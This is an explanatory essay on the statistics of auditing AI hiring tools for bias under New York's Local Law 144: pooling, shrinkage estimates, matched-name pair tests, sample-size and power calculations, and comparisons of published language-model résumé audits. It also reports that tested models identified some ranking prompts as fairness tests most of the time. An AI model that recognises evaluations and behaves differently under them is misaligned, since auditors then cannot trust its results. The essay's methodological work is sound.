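The uncorrected figure for White applicants is close to what chance alone might produce, so it is a useful baseline. The figure for Black applicants is nine times as high, and after the correction only about four of the 82 positions should be false alarms. It is less clear which column matters in law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an enforcement agency could select the employers whose results look bad, so the uncorrected results may be just as relevant.

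The 82 positions were large. They received 26% of all Black applicants' applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as their most selected group, another 11,513 of 39,986 applications would have succeeded, a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with less than six in the pooled data. Some of the gap may be chance, since selecting positions by statistical significance favors exaggerated gaps, but with almost 500 Black applications per position on average, chance can't explain much of it.

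Grouping similar jobs hid adverse impact nearly as much as pooling all jobs did. The overall ratio for each race was above 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact against them before correction.

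The position-by-position analysis left out more than half of the positions. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of 1,746 positions for Black applicants. Race was missing for about 60% of all applicants, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask for it. An auditor might therefore have no race data at all for some employers, however many people applied.

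The minimum of 30 applicants is also low, because it counts applicants of every race. With the study's racial mix, a position with 30 would have about three Black applicants, and a model that rejected all three would still not fail the z-test. Such positions are included in the 772 but could hardly ever be among the 82. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate adverse impact, because positions were excluded and because some applicants with no recorded race belong to the affected groups.

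The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't measure how qualified the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The results show unequal outcomes, which are the starting point for a disparate-impact case, but they don't show that any employer broke the law. Other vendors' tools, such as résumé screeners, may behave differently.

The study found a second effect of sharing a vendor, which an audit of selection rates would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, rejections followed the pattern expected of independent decisions. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated wider job searches through pymetrics, an applicant needed 25 applications, instead of ten, to bring the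 chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%.

The researchers' first recommendation is that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, which they note may conflict with the city's worked example. Employers may pool data if they use "the same" tool, but neither the rule nor the department's answers define when two models are the same tool. In the study, pymetrics used 555 different models, and only 42 of them served more than one employer. If every model counts separately, most of the employers in the study would have nobody to pool with. If the vendor's whole product counts as one tool, the law allows the pooled figure of 0.90.

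Testing each job separately makes our firm's sample-size problem worse. If it hires for four jobs, it has about ten Black applicants for each, too few for a significance test to flag a disadvantage, however large.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between analyzing each firm alone and treating all firms as one. It uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that every firm has its own true rate and that these rates vary around a common average. The less data a firm has, the further the model moves its estimate towards the average.

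Suppose our firm and the nine others each have 40 Black applicants. Our tool advances 10 of them, and the other firms' tools advance 3, 9, 10, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 14. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume every firm's tool advances 30% of White applicants. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the average. The firms advance 110 of 400 Black applicants, or 27.5%.
2. Find how much the rates would vary by chance. If every firm had a true rate of 27.5%, the variance would be 0.275 × 0.725 / 40, or about 50 in squared percentage points. That is a standard error of 7.1 points.
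3. Find how much the rates really vary. The variance of the ten observed rates is 68, so about 18 remains after subtracting chance. The true rates therefore seem to have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.
4. Give each firm's own data a weight equal to the true variance divided by the total, 18 / (18 + 50), or 0.27.

Each firm's estimate is then:

average + weight × (own rate − average)

For our firm this is 27.5% + 0.27 × (25% − 27.5%), or 26.8%. The table compares the impact ratios from the three approaches.

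| Firm | Black applicants advanced | Own data only | Partial pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our firm | 10 of 40 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Highest rate | 14 of 40 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Lowest rate | 3 of 40 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Partial pooling hardly changes our firm's ratio but makes it more precise. The 95% interval for the Black rate runs from about 11% to 39% using only the firm's own data, and from about 20% to 34% with partial pooling, as if the firm had 150 Black applicants instead of 40. This interval is still a little too narrow, because the calculation treats the average and the spread as known, and ten firms are too few to estimate either very well.

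Partial pooling can hide a real disparity, as the last row shows. The tool at that firm advanced Black applicants at a quarter of the White rate, but partial pooling raised the ratio to 0.74, a mild failure of the four-fifths rule. If the firm's true rate for Black applicants were 27.5%, it would advance three or fewer of its 40 Black applicants only about once in 580 years. A z-test on the firm's own data gives a difference of 3.0 standard errors, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for ten firms. The disparity is therefore very probably real, and the pooled estimate removes most of it.

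The model does so because it assumes the firms' true rates follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 4.3 points, a firm 20 points below the average is almost impossible. The other nine firms vary less than chance alone would predict, so all of the apparent variation comes from one firm, but the model spreads that firm's difference over all ten. That firm might have set a different cut-off or trained the tool on a different group of employees.

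Shrinkage hides an outlier when the outlier is small and the other firms resemble one another. A firm with 400 Black applicants, of whom 30 advanced, would have the same 7.5% rate, but its own data would get a weight of 0.79 and its ratio would be 0.39. Partial pooling is therefore most likely to hide the disparity at the small firm with the worst tool. Its estimates are more accurate on average, but an audit is meant to find firms that differ from the average. An auditor should therefore test every firm's own data before shrinking the estimates, and publish both the firm's own ratio and the partially pooled one. New York's requirements are a minimum and the DCWP allows auditors to add explanations, so a pooled audit can apparently include a partially pooled estimate next to the required ratio.

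### Estimating small groups from similar ones

Researchers who evaluate medical models have used the same idea for small groups of patients within one dataset. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that predicts heart disease, tested on a few thousand Americans. Only about 1.3% of them would be Black men aged 39 to 52, a few dozen people at most. But the results for White men of the same age and for younger Black men give the auditor some information about how the model scores this group.

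Miller and colleagues fit a second model, the evaluation model, to the scores of all patients. It describes how scores are distributed for each combination of outcome and group, and estimates each group's distribution partly from the data of related groups. The auditor then calculates error rates from the fitted distributions instead of from a few dozen patients. Miller and colleagues tested this on partly simulated heart data and on hospital readmissions by auditing small samples and comparing the results with those from the full data. Their estimates for small groups were consistently more accurate than the usual ones.

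They also check whether the evaluation model performs better on held-out patients than a simple curve fitted to each group alone. If the simple curve clearly does better and no other evaluation model beats it, the auditor should return to the ordinary estimates. This check would be weak at our firm, where holding out some of 40 people would leave too few to judge either model.

The method needs scores, but many hiring tools report only who advanced. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for scores in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* by modeling the metric itself, such as a selection rate. Their example is a set of 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Evaluators usually leave such small groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

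Herlihy and colleagues treat each group's observed rate as a noisy measurement and fit one regression to all the rates. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, is a baseline plus an effect for each attribute and each combination of attributes. A penalty pulls the effects towards zero unless the data support them. With little data the estimates stay close to what the separate attributes predict, and with enough data they approach the observed rates. On the diabetes data and a set of speech recordings, their method was more accurate than Miller and colleagues' and considerably more accurate than the standard approach, especially for small groups.

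The penalty carries the same risk as shrinking firms' estimates. A tool might treat Black men and White women fairly but still disadvantage Black women. In a small sample, the penalty will remove most of this combination effect from the estimate.

*SureMap* (2024) extends the approach to several datasets at once, which is closer to the position of a vendor with many clients. In one test it estimated results for groups in fifty states from a tenth of the data. Its typical error was roughly half that of using each state's data alone, but its estimates were worse in two states. A simpler method of shrinking towards a common center improved the estimates in all fifty, though usually by less. In a second test *SureMap* cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on every task, while the simpler method did much worse on the tasks furthest from the center. Those tasks correspond to our firm with three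 of 40, so the choice of method matters most for the firms that an audit most needs to find. Some more recent methods, such as the size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues, instead evaluate each group without using data from similar ones.

All of these methods assume that the borrowed data are relevant. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups can mislead when the groups differ in ways that also affect the outcome, or when some people are more likely than others to enter the data. It recommends that auditors state their causal assumptions and reweight the data to correct for such differences. If our firm fills only selective jobs, for example, the auditor should give most of the weight to the other firms' applicants for selective jobs. Reweighting reduces the effective size of the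 pool, so the firm loses some of the benefit of pooling.

### Adding up years while the tool changes

A firm that can't find partners can pool its own data from several years. New York requires a new audit every year but does not limit the data to that year. The rule's example of sufficient data covers three years. With three years of data, our firm would have 120 Black applicants and a 54% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.70.

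The vendor will probably update the tool during the years being pooled. If the tool treats both groups alike for four years and an update then lowers the true ratio to 0.70, the firm's five-year pooled ratio will be 0.94 on average, because four of the five years came before the update. If the ratio was instead 0.70 for two years before the vendor fixed the tool, the five-year average would be 0.88, which doesn't match either version.

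The firm can't settle the matter by comparing one year with the next. When the selection rate for Black applicants rises from 21% to 30%, the nine-point change is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is almost ten points with 40 Black applicants each year.

One compromise is to give older data less weight. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, a harmful update in the last year lowers the five-year ratio to 0.85 instead of 0.94. The estimate is less precise, however, because the firm's 200 Black applicants then provide only as much precision as about 113 equally weighted ones. A hierarchical model can also treat years as it treats firms, but it has the same weakness, because it treats a sudden change in one year as noise.

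A better solution is to keep the old applications and run the current version of the tool on them all. The same tool then scores every applicant, and only the mix of applicants changes over time. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they asked pymetrics to score 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models. They got results for only 939 applicants, because the company had changed its systems over the years. A small firm would need its vendor to do this, and would have to keep the applications, which privacy rules may forbid. New York would probably class the new scores as test data, since the employer never used them to assess anyone. An audit could use them only if the firm's historical data were insufficient, as our firm's are. Updates are a much bigger problem for AI systems that change every few weeks.

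Readers can seldom check any of this from the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others used newer data or a mixture. The reports included no version number or other sign of whether the tool had changed substantially, so a change in the ratio could come from a different tool, different applicants or chance. For 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

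### The same results in several firms' audits

Pooling can also make one audit look like several. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in audits posted by different employers. They counted results as duplicates if the tool, its type, the group and the number of applications matched, and they generally required the impact ratio and the dates of the data to match too. Audits from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. For instance, one row of Pfizer's 2023 results by gender matched a row in Burlington's table for interns and new graduates.

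All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one covered tools from the vendor HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't establish the cause in every case. Pooling is a plausible explanation and the city allows it, so the duplicates are not evidence of misconduct. But applicants to the four employers couldn't tell how much of the result came from the company they were applying to.

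Duplicates also mislead anyone who counts audits. Suppose that four firms like ours use one tool and that each publishes a pass from a z-test. With 40 Black applicants, the z-test passes 76% of tools with a true ratio of 0.70 and 97.6% of fair ones. If there was a 20% chance of bias beforehand, four independent passes would lower it to:

(0.2 × 0.76⁴) / (0.2 × 0.76⁴ + 0.8 × 0.976⁴) ≈ 8%

If all four firms published the same analysis of the same data, their passes count as one, and the same formula without the fourth powers gives about 16%.

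Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the law require auditors to explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered the data. For a small firm, it would be enough to add the number of employers in the pool, the number of applicants the firm contributed, and the firm's own selection rates next to the pooled ones. Our firm's readers would then see 10 of 40 beside the pooled figure, and readers at the firm with the lowest rate would see 3 of 40.

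## Testing the tool with constructed applicants

Our firm has only about 40 Black applicants a year, but its auditor can make up as many applications as needed, put them through the tool and compare the results. A well-designed test needs a few hundred applications to detect a disparity that would take about five years to show up in the firm's own records. New York's rule also accepts badly designed tests, which produce reassuring results that don't reflect how the tool behaves.

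### New York's rule on test data

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection allows a firm to be audited on test data if it has too little real data or doesn't collect demographic data. It defines test data as any data that did not come from employers' real use of the tool. The department set almost no standards for test data because it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop.

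Of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% used test data. In at least one audit, published for the company Landed, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a Python function that returns random numbers. If every score comes from the same range, the scores depend on neither the applicants' race nor the tool, and whether the audit passes the four-fifths rule depends on how many applicants the auditor invents. With 1,000 in each of seven racial groups, the lowest scoring rate will typically be about 0.92 of the highest, which passes, but with 40 in each group it will typically be about 0.65, which fails.

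The HackerRank audit had a different flaw. Everyone in every group passed, for a selection rate of 1.000, so the results can't show who would fail a harder test.

Auditors still use constructed applicants, as the rules permit. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (June 2026) assessed an interviewing tool from Eightfold on synthetic interviews in which only the candidate's name signaled race or sex. The auditor warned that real interviews might differ, but did not change its opinion. Varying only the name doesn't test how a tool responds to the way people from different backgrounds talk about their work.

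PwC had not yet deployed its tool, so its auditor calculated selection rates from the firm's historical data (PwC, 2026). Under the city's definitions, these would also count as test data, even though they describe real applicants.

### Building matched pairs

The most informative constructed data come from a paired test, in which two applications are identical except for a sign of group membership. Economists have long run such tests on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known one, from 2004, in which résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with distinctively Black names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls these experiments the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is built into the design. It also notes that it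 is expensive to write dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and to repeat the exercise whenever a vendor retrains its model.

A small firm could do it in four steps:

1. Collect realistic applications for the job. Our firm already has 400 from last year, and can remove the names and anything else that identifies the applicant.
2. Make two copies of each and change only the sign of group membership, usually the name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also adds an award or a role in an organization that hints at the applicant's group.
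3. Run both copies through the tool with the same job advertisement and settings. If the tool compares candidates side by side, run each comparison in both orders, as *Monocultural Biases* (2026) does.
4. Count how many pairs had the same result and how many had different ones.

Suppose the firm does this with 160 résumés:

| | Black version advanced | Black version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
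| White version advanced | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| White version rejected | 5 | 107 | 112 |
| Total | 34 | 126 | 160 |

The selection rates are 30% and 21%, an impact ratio of 0.71. The 136 pairs with matching results add the same number of people to both groups, so they cancel out of the comparison. The gap comes entirely from the 24 pairs that differ:

(19 − 5) / 160 = 8.75 points

If the name made no difference, each of those 24 pairs would be equally likely to favor either version, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 5:

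p = 2 × [C(24, 19) + C(24, 20) + … + C(24, 24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.7%

The auditor would flag this tool. The tool would pass a z-test on the same totals that treated the two columns of applications as 320 different people, because the difference would be 1.79 standard errors. Most of the variation in hiring decisions comes from some résumés being stronger than others, and pairing removes that variation.

The test can't flag a difference unless the tool gives the two versions different results in at least six pairs. If only five pairs differ and all five favor the White version, the p-value is 6.25%, whether the auditor ran 50 pairs or 5,000.

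### How many pairs

The power of the test depends on the number of differing pairs and on how one-sided they are. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% for the White versions of a set of résumés and 21% for the Black versions, and that it selects only the White version in 12% of pairs and only the Black version in 3%. Then 15% of pairs differ, and 80% of those favor the White version. With 20 differing pairs, the test flags the tool if at least 15 go the same way, and the chance that at least 15 favor the White version is 80.4%. The auditor therefore needs about 133 pairs (20 / 0.15) to expect 20 differing pairs. That number also varies by chance, so about 160 pairs is safer.

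An auditor doesn't know in advance how many pairs will differ, and the answer changes a lot with it. The gap is nine points in every row of this table:

| How the name affects the result | Pairs that differ | Differing pairs that favor the White version | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only ever hurts the Black version | 9% | 100% | About 90 |
| It usually hurts the Black version | 15% | 80% | About 160 |
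| The two results are as unrelated as two strangers' | 38% | 62% | About 380 |

Pairing has no advantage in the last row, since the formula for unpaired groups requires 364 people in each group. If a tool gives different answers when it reads the same résumé twice, its results will be closer to that row. An auditor should therefore run identical copies of some résumés through the tool to measure its inconsistency before deciding how many pairs to build.

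Constructed pairs also make the non-inferiority test feasible. If a fair tool advances 30% of each group and gives the two applicants different outcomes in 15% of pairs, about 220 pairs are enough to rule out a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 with 80% power. Our firm would need nearly ten years of real applicants to run the same test.

### Qistas: calculating power in advance

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, calculated their sample sizes before running any models. Their protocol tests whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike. One part sends a model pairs of harmless requests that differ only in the community they mention, and counts the pairs in which the model answers one request and refuses the other.

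They first planned 30 such pairs. Assuming that 30% would differ, they would have had nine differing pairs, which give 80% power only if 91% of differing pairs tend to go the same way. They raised the number to 50 pairs, which should leave 15 that differ and lowers the required share to 84%. The test is still crude, because if differing pairs split 75 to 25, it needs about 30 of them for 80% power, or 60% of the bank.

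The protocol also sets rules for reporting weak results. The analysis software automatically labels any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports an interval but no test. A finding of no effect must include the smallest effect the test could have detected. Both rules would make New York's audits much less misleading, though 25 pairs is a lenient minimum. If outcomes differ in 30% of 25 pairs, the test relies on only seven or eight pairs, and it has 80% power only when about 97% of differing pairs favor the same group.

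Good pairs were hard to write. When Alseelawi reviewed an early set of 25 groups of questions, 24 failed at least one check. Three prompts asked the model for balance or equal depth, which is the behavior the test was meant to observe. Others changed two things at once. After several more rounds of writing, the bank had 201 items but only 16 refusal pairs, too few to test under the protocol's rule. Nobody has yet run a model on the bank.

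### A thousand variants of ten résumés

Software can put a hundred names on one résumé in seconds, but pairs built on the same résumé tend to have similar results. A thousand pairs built from ten résumés therefore provide less evidence than a thousand built from different résumés. The tool may advance an excellent résumé or reject a very weak one whatever the name, in which case more names only produce more ties. The name changes the result only for borderline résumés, and a set of ten may include four of those or none.

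Statisticians account for this with the design effect. If each template (here, a résumé) produces m pairs, and the results of pairs from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of pairs = number of pairs / design effect

Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume two pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3 in one part of their protocol. This gives a design effect of 1.3, so 100 pairs are equivalent to 77 independent ones. With the same correlation, a thousand pairs made from ten résumés have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, and are equivalent to about 33 independent pairs. Making ten thousand pairs from those ten résumés would still give about 33, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation. Our firm would learn far more from using each of its 400 old résumés once.

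The correlation between pairs in the same group can also be close to zero. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs, four for each of 6,006 job postings. Their confidence intervals account for this grouping but are almost exactly as wide as they would be if all the pairs were independent. Each pair had a newly generated education and work history, so the four pairs shared only the posting. An auditor who reuses résumés should estimate the correlation rather than assume it is negligible.

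Names need variety as well. If an audit uses five names for Black women, it may measure reactions to those five names.

### What paired audits of language models have found

Many résumé screeners now run on large language models, and researchers have tested these models on a scale that no small firm could match. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models fictitious candidates for real entry-level job postings and asked whether to give each one a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and seven favored Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, at the 1% significance level. Most of the later models also favored women.

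These gaps are real but small. The racial gaps all leave an impact ratio above 0.9, so every model would pass the four-fifths rule on race. A test with our firm's 160 pairs would probably miss them all. It takes about 1,050 pairs to reliably detect the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo and about 8,000 to detect the 0.61-point gap in GPT-4o-mini. The largest gap was between the sexes. Claude 3 Haiku advanced women at a rate 5.8 points higher than it did men, and with a callback rate of about 25%, that puts the impact ratio at roughly 0.8.

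An average gap near zero can also hide many inconsistent decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two versions different results in 2,803 pairs, 1,382 favoring the White name and 1,421 the Black one. The model advanced only about 13% of candidates, so nearly half of its callbacks came from pairs in which it rejected the other version. Neither group is worse off, but an individual applicant rejected this way would have good reason to complain.

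*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found much less. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and used only names to signal race and sex. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalized some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal and didn't find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the models rated applications one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study.

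The researchers took unusual care to show what their null result could rule out. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered them. A disparity of 0.50 came out as 0.48, while one of 0.10 came out as 0.08 and was indistinguishable from zero. For hiring, they collected more rankings until they could exclude a penalty as large as the biggest in the aid study, but they couldn't exclude a penalty that large in lending or triage. The weak point is that all the hiring results come from just 12 base profiles.

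Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, each prompted both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert, estimated a salary for every version. Male versions received a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and prompt, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

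| Audit | Size | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | 14 | Callback gap from 2.12 points in favor of White names to 3.01 in favor of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 40,726 requests, 12 base profiles per domain | 5 | No significant difference after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | 5 | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |

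Two of these audits tested GPT-4o-mini and got opposite results. Gao and colleagues found that it advanced women 1.85 points more often than men, while Keita and colleagues found that, acting as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. The audits set the model different tasks and also constructed their pairs differently. In Keita's résumés the man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager", to reproduce the way people often describe men and women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The wording explained the rest, so treating the whole gap as a response to gender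 alone would overstate that response.

Earlier studies also disagreed. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In another 2025 study, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

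A small firm therefore can't look up whether AI, or even a named model, is biased. It has to test the product it uses, with its own job advertisements and the vendor's prompts, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. A vendor that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini could have reversed the direction of the gap while telling its customers only that the software had improved.

The format of the test also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them all equal, as they did when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the candidates' qualifications also varied. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank at least as much as any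 demographic difference did. Running each version separately avoids ties and order effects, but the auditor should still vary the résumés enough that the prompts look like ordinary work.

### What constructed applicants leave out

A paired test holds everything but the name constant, so it can't detect a disparity that works through anything else. Suppose our firm's tool ignores names but marks down people with a gap in their employment. It advances 36% of applicants without a gap and 6% of those with one. If half of the firm's Black applicants and a fifth of its White applicants have gaps, it will advance:

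White applicants: 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 6% = 30%

Black applicants: 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 6% = 21%

The tool's impact ratio is 0.70, but it looks fair in a paired test. Both versions of every résumé have the same employment history, including any gaps, so no pair differs. A disparate-impact case depends on a separate question, whether such gaps are relevant to the job. PopResume, a 2026 study cited by Keita and colleagues, separates disparities that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies, but doing so requires data on how real people's backgrounds differ.

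The test can also overstate how much names affect the firm's own applicants. Researchers choose names that strongly suggest one group, while many of the 40 Black applicants will have names like Williams, which are almost as common among White people. A tool that penalizes just distinctively Black names would affect only some of the 40.

How well the signal works varies by group. Keita and colleagues gave four models 504 complete profiles, with names, affiliations and languages, and asked which group each person belonged to. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic profiles, but in only 48% for Native American profiles and 8% for White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A null result for Native American applicants could mean that the tool treats them fairly or that it didn't detect the signal. New York's table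 also has a category for people of two or more races, which no list of names can represent. Names also hint at income, education and citizenship, so a gap in results between two names isn't always a response to race.

Finally, the test covers only the tool's output. Gerchick and colleagues point out that a candidate often passes through several tools and several people. Our firm's recruiters might overrule low scores for some applicants and not for others, or read only the top ten names on the list. A test of the whole process would have to slip the constructed applications in among the real ones. The 160 pairs would add 320 fictitious applications to the firm's 400, and recruiters who spotted them would probably act differently.

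## Audits of AI systems with millions of users

A company whose AI system handles 100 million requests a year can compare a million men with a million women and measure the gap to within a fraction of a percentage point. It has enough data for broad comparisons like this one, but it can face the same shortage as a small firm when the auditor examines a particular use of the system. Large companies also don't know the race of most of their users, and their systems change more often than a small firm's hiring tool does.

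### Differences too small to matter

Suppose a system approves 30.0% of a million men and 29.8% of a million women. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.300 × 0.700 / 1,000,000 + 0.298 × 0.702 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00065

The gap of 0.2 percentage points is 3.1 standard errors from zero, so a z-test flags the system even at the 1% level, although its impact ratio is 0.99. At our firm, the same test would usually pass a tool with a true impact ratio of 0.70.

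Almost no real system treats two groups exactly alike, so with enough data a test for any difference will almost always find one. A test against a set margin, such as the non-inferiority test, is more useful here. The 95% confidence interval for this system's ratio runs from 0.989 to 0.998, so the data rule out a ratio below 0.8, 0.9 or 0.98, but not one below 0.99.

Whether a company passes depends on the margin, so the auditor has to set it before anyone sees the results. If the ratio is already known to be 0.93, the company can pass by choosing a margin of 0.90, and a critic can fail it by choosing 0.95, without either making a statistical error.

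Even when the ratio is near 1, the gap can affect many people. Here the 0.2-percentage-point gap amounts to 2,000 women in every million. That hardly matters if the system recommends articles, but it might if the system approves emergency loans. An auditor of a large system can therefore set the margin partly by asking how many wrongful refusals the company would accept.

### Where the data run out again

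An average over 100 million uses can hide poor performance for one group, in one language, at one customer. To find such a problem, the auditor has to divide the uses into cells and compare them. The table assumes an even spread of uses across cells and a selection rate of 30%. Its last column gives the smallest disparity that a z-test would detect with 80% power between two cells of that size.

| Uses divided by | Cells | Uses per cell | Detectable impact ratio |
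|---|---|---|---|
| 14 groups by race and sex | 14 | 7.1 million | 0.998 |
| The same, and 10 tasks | 140 | 714,000 | 0.993 |
| The same, and 20 languages | 2,800 | 35,700 | 0.97 |
| The same, and 100 deployers | 280,000 | 357 | 0.70 |

The company's 357 uses per cell are just short of the 364 applicants per group that a firm would need to detect a ratio of 0.70. Detecting a ratio of 0.80 would take about 860 uses per cell, or 240 million in total, and detecting 0.90 would take about 3,550 per cell, or a billion in total.

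Real uses are much less evenly spread. Suppose one deployer accounts for 0.1% of uses, one task for 5%, one language for 1% and one group for 0.5%. If these shares are independent, all four will occur together once every four years on average.

Dividing the data also increases the number of tests. Comparing 13 groups with the group selected most often, in each of the 20,000 combinations of task, language and deployer, takes 260,000 tests. At the 5% level, a fair system would produce about 13,000 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would require a difference of 5.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, and would raise the number of uses needed per cell to detect a ratio of 0.70 from 364 to about 1,700.

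Ordinary test data can also contain few records for some groups or outcomes. *Same Model, Different People* audits conventional prediction models on test sets of about 20,000 to 76,000 records. For 30 of the 90 fairness statistics, changing the decision on a single record moved the result by more than 0.1 points, because some groups were small or had few positive cases.

Outsiders often can't list the cells an audit should cover, because they don't know who a developer's customers are. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose whom they serve their models to, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study how development choices affect fairness later.

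### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some harms are much rarer than a rejected application. An AI assistant might insult a user's ethnic group once in 100,000 conversations, and a test of a thousand conversations would probably miss it.

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean test, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

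(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent trials finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A test of 1,000 trials with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than 100 failures in 100 million uses, a developer would need three million trials without a failure.

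The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Because of the design effect, a thousand prompts built from ten templates might provide only as much information as 33 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 9%.

Comparing rare harms between groups takes even more data. Suppose a system insults one group in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another group in 2 of every 10,000. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 235,000 conversations per group. A test with 1,000 conversations per group would find no insults in either group about three-quarters of the time, and a reader could easily mistake that result for evidence of equal treatment.

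### What developers report about their own tests

AI developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions about people who differ in age, race, disability or other attributes. One question mentions two organizers of a book club, aged 78 and 22, and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text adds a sentence that shows who it was.

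Mythos 5.1 got all the ambiguous questions right and 89.9% of the settled ones. The benchmark's bias score is zero if a model's errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. The model scored 0.03% on the ambiguous questions and −0.91% on the settled ones.

The system card doesn't give enough information to tell whether the score of −0.91% is statistically different from zero. It gives neither the number of questions nor a confidence interval for this benchmark, and it sets no score that would count as a failure. If all the model's errors on the settled questions were answers of "unknown", the benchmark's usual formula implies that the model failed to answer about 10.9% of the questions whose correct answer fits a stereotype and 9.3% of those whose correct answer contradicts one. That difference would be significant at the 5% level only with more than about 5,000 questions. Anthropic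 also notes that it had updated the software that runs the benchmark, so earlier models' scores differ slightly from those in their own system cards.

The same document prints margins of error for other tests, but not for perfect scores. In a test of election-related requests, Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts, with a margin of 0.66 percentage points. It refused none of the 300 harmless prompts, and the table lists no margin for that 0%. If the 300 prompts are independent trials, the true refusal rate could be as high as 1%.

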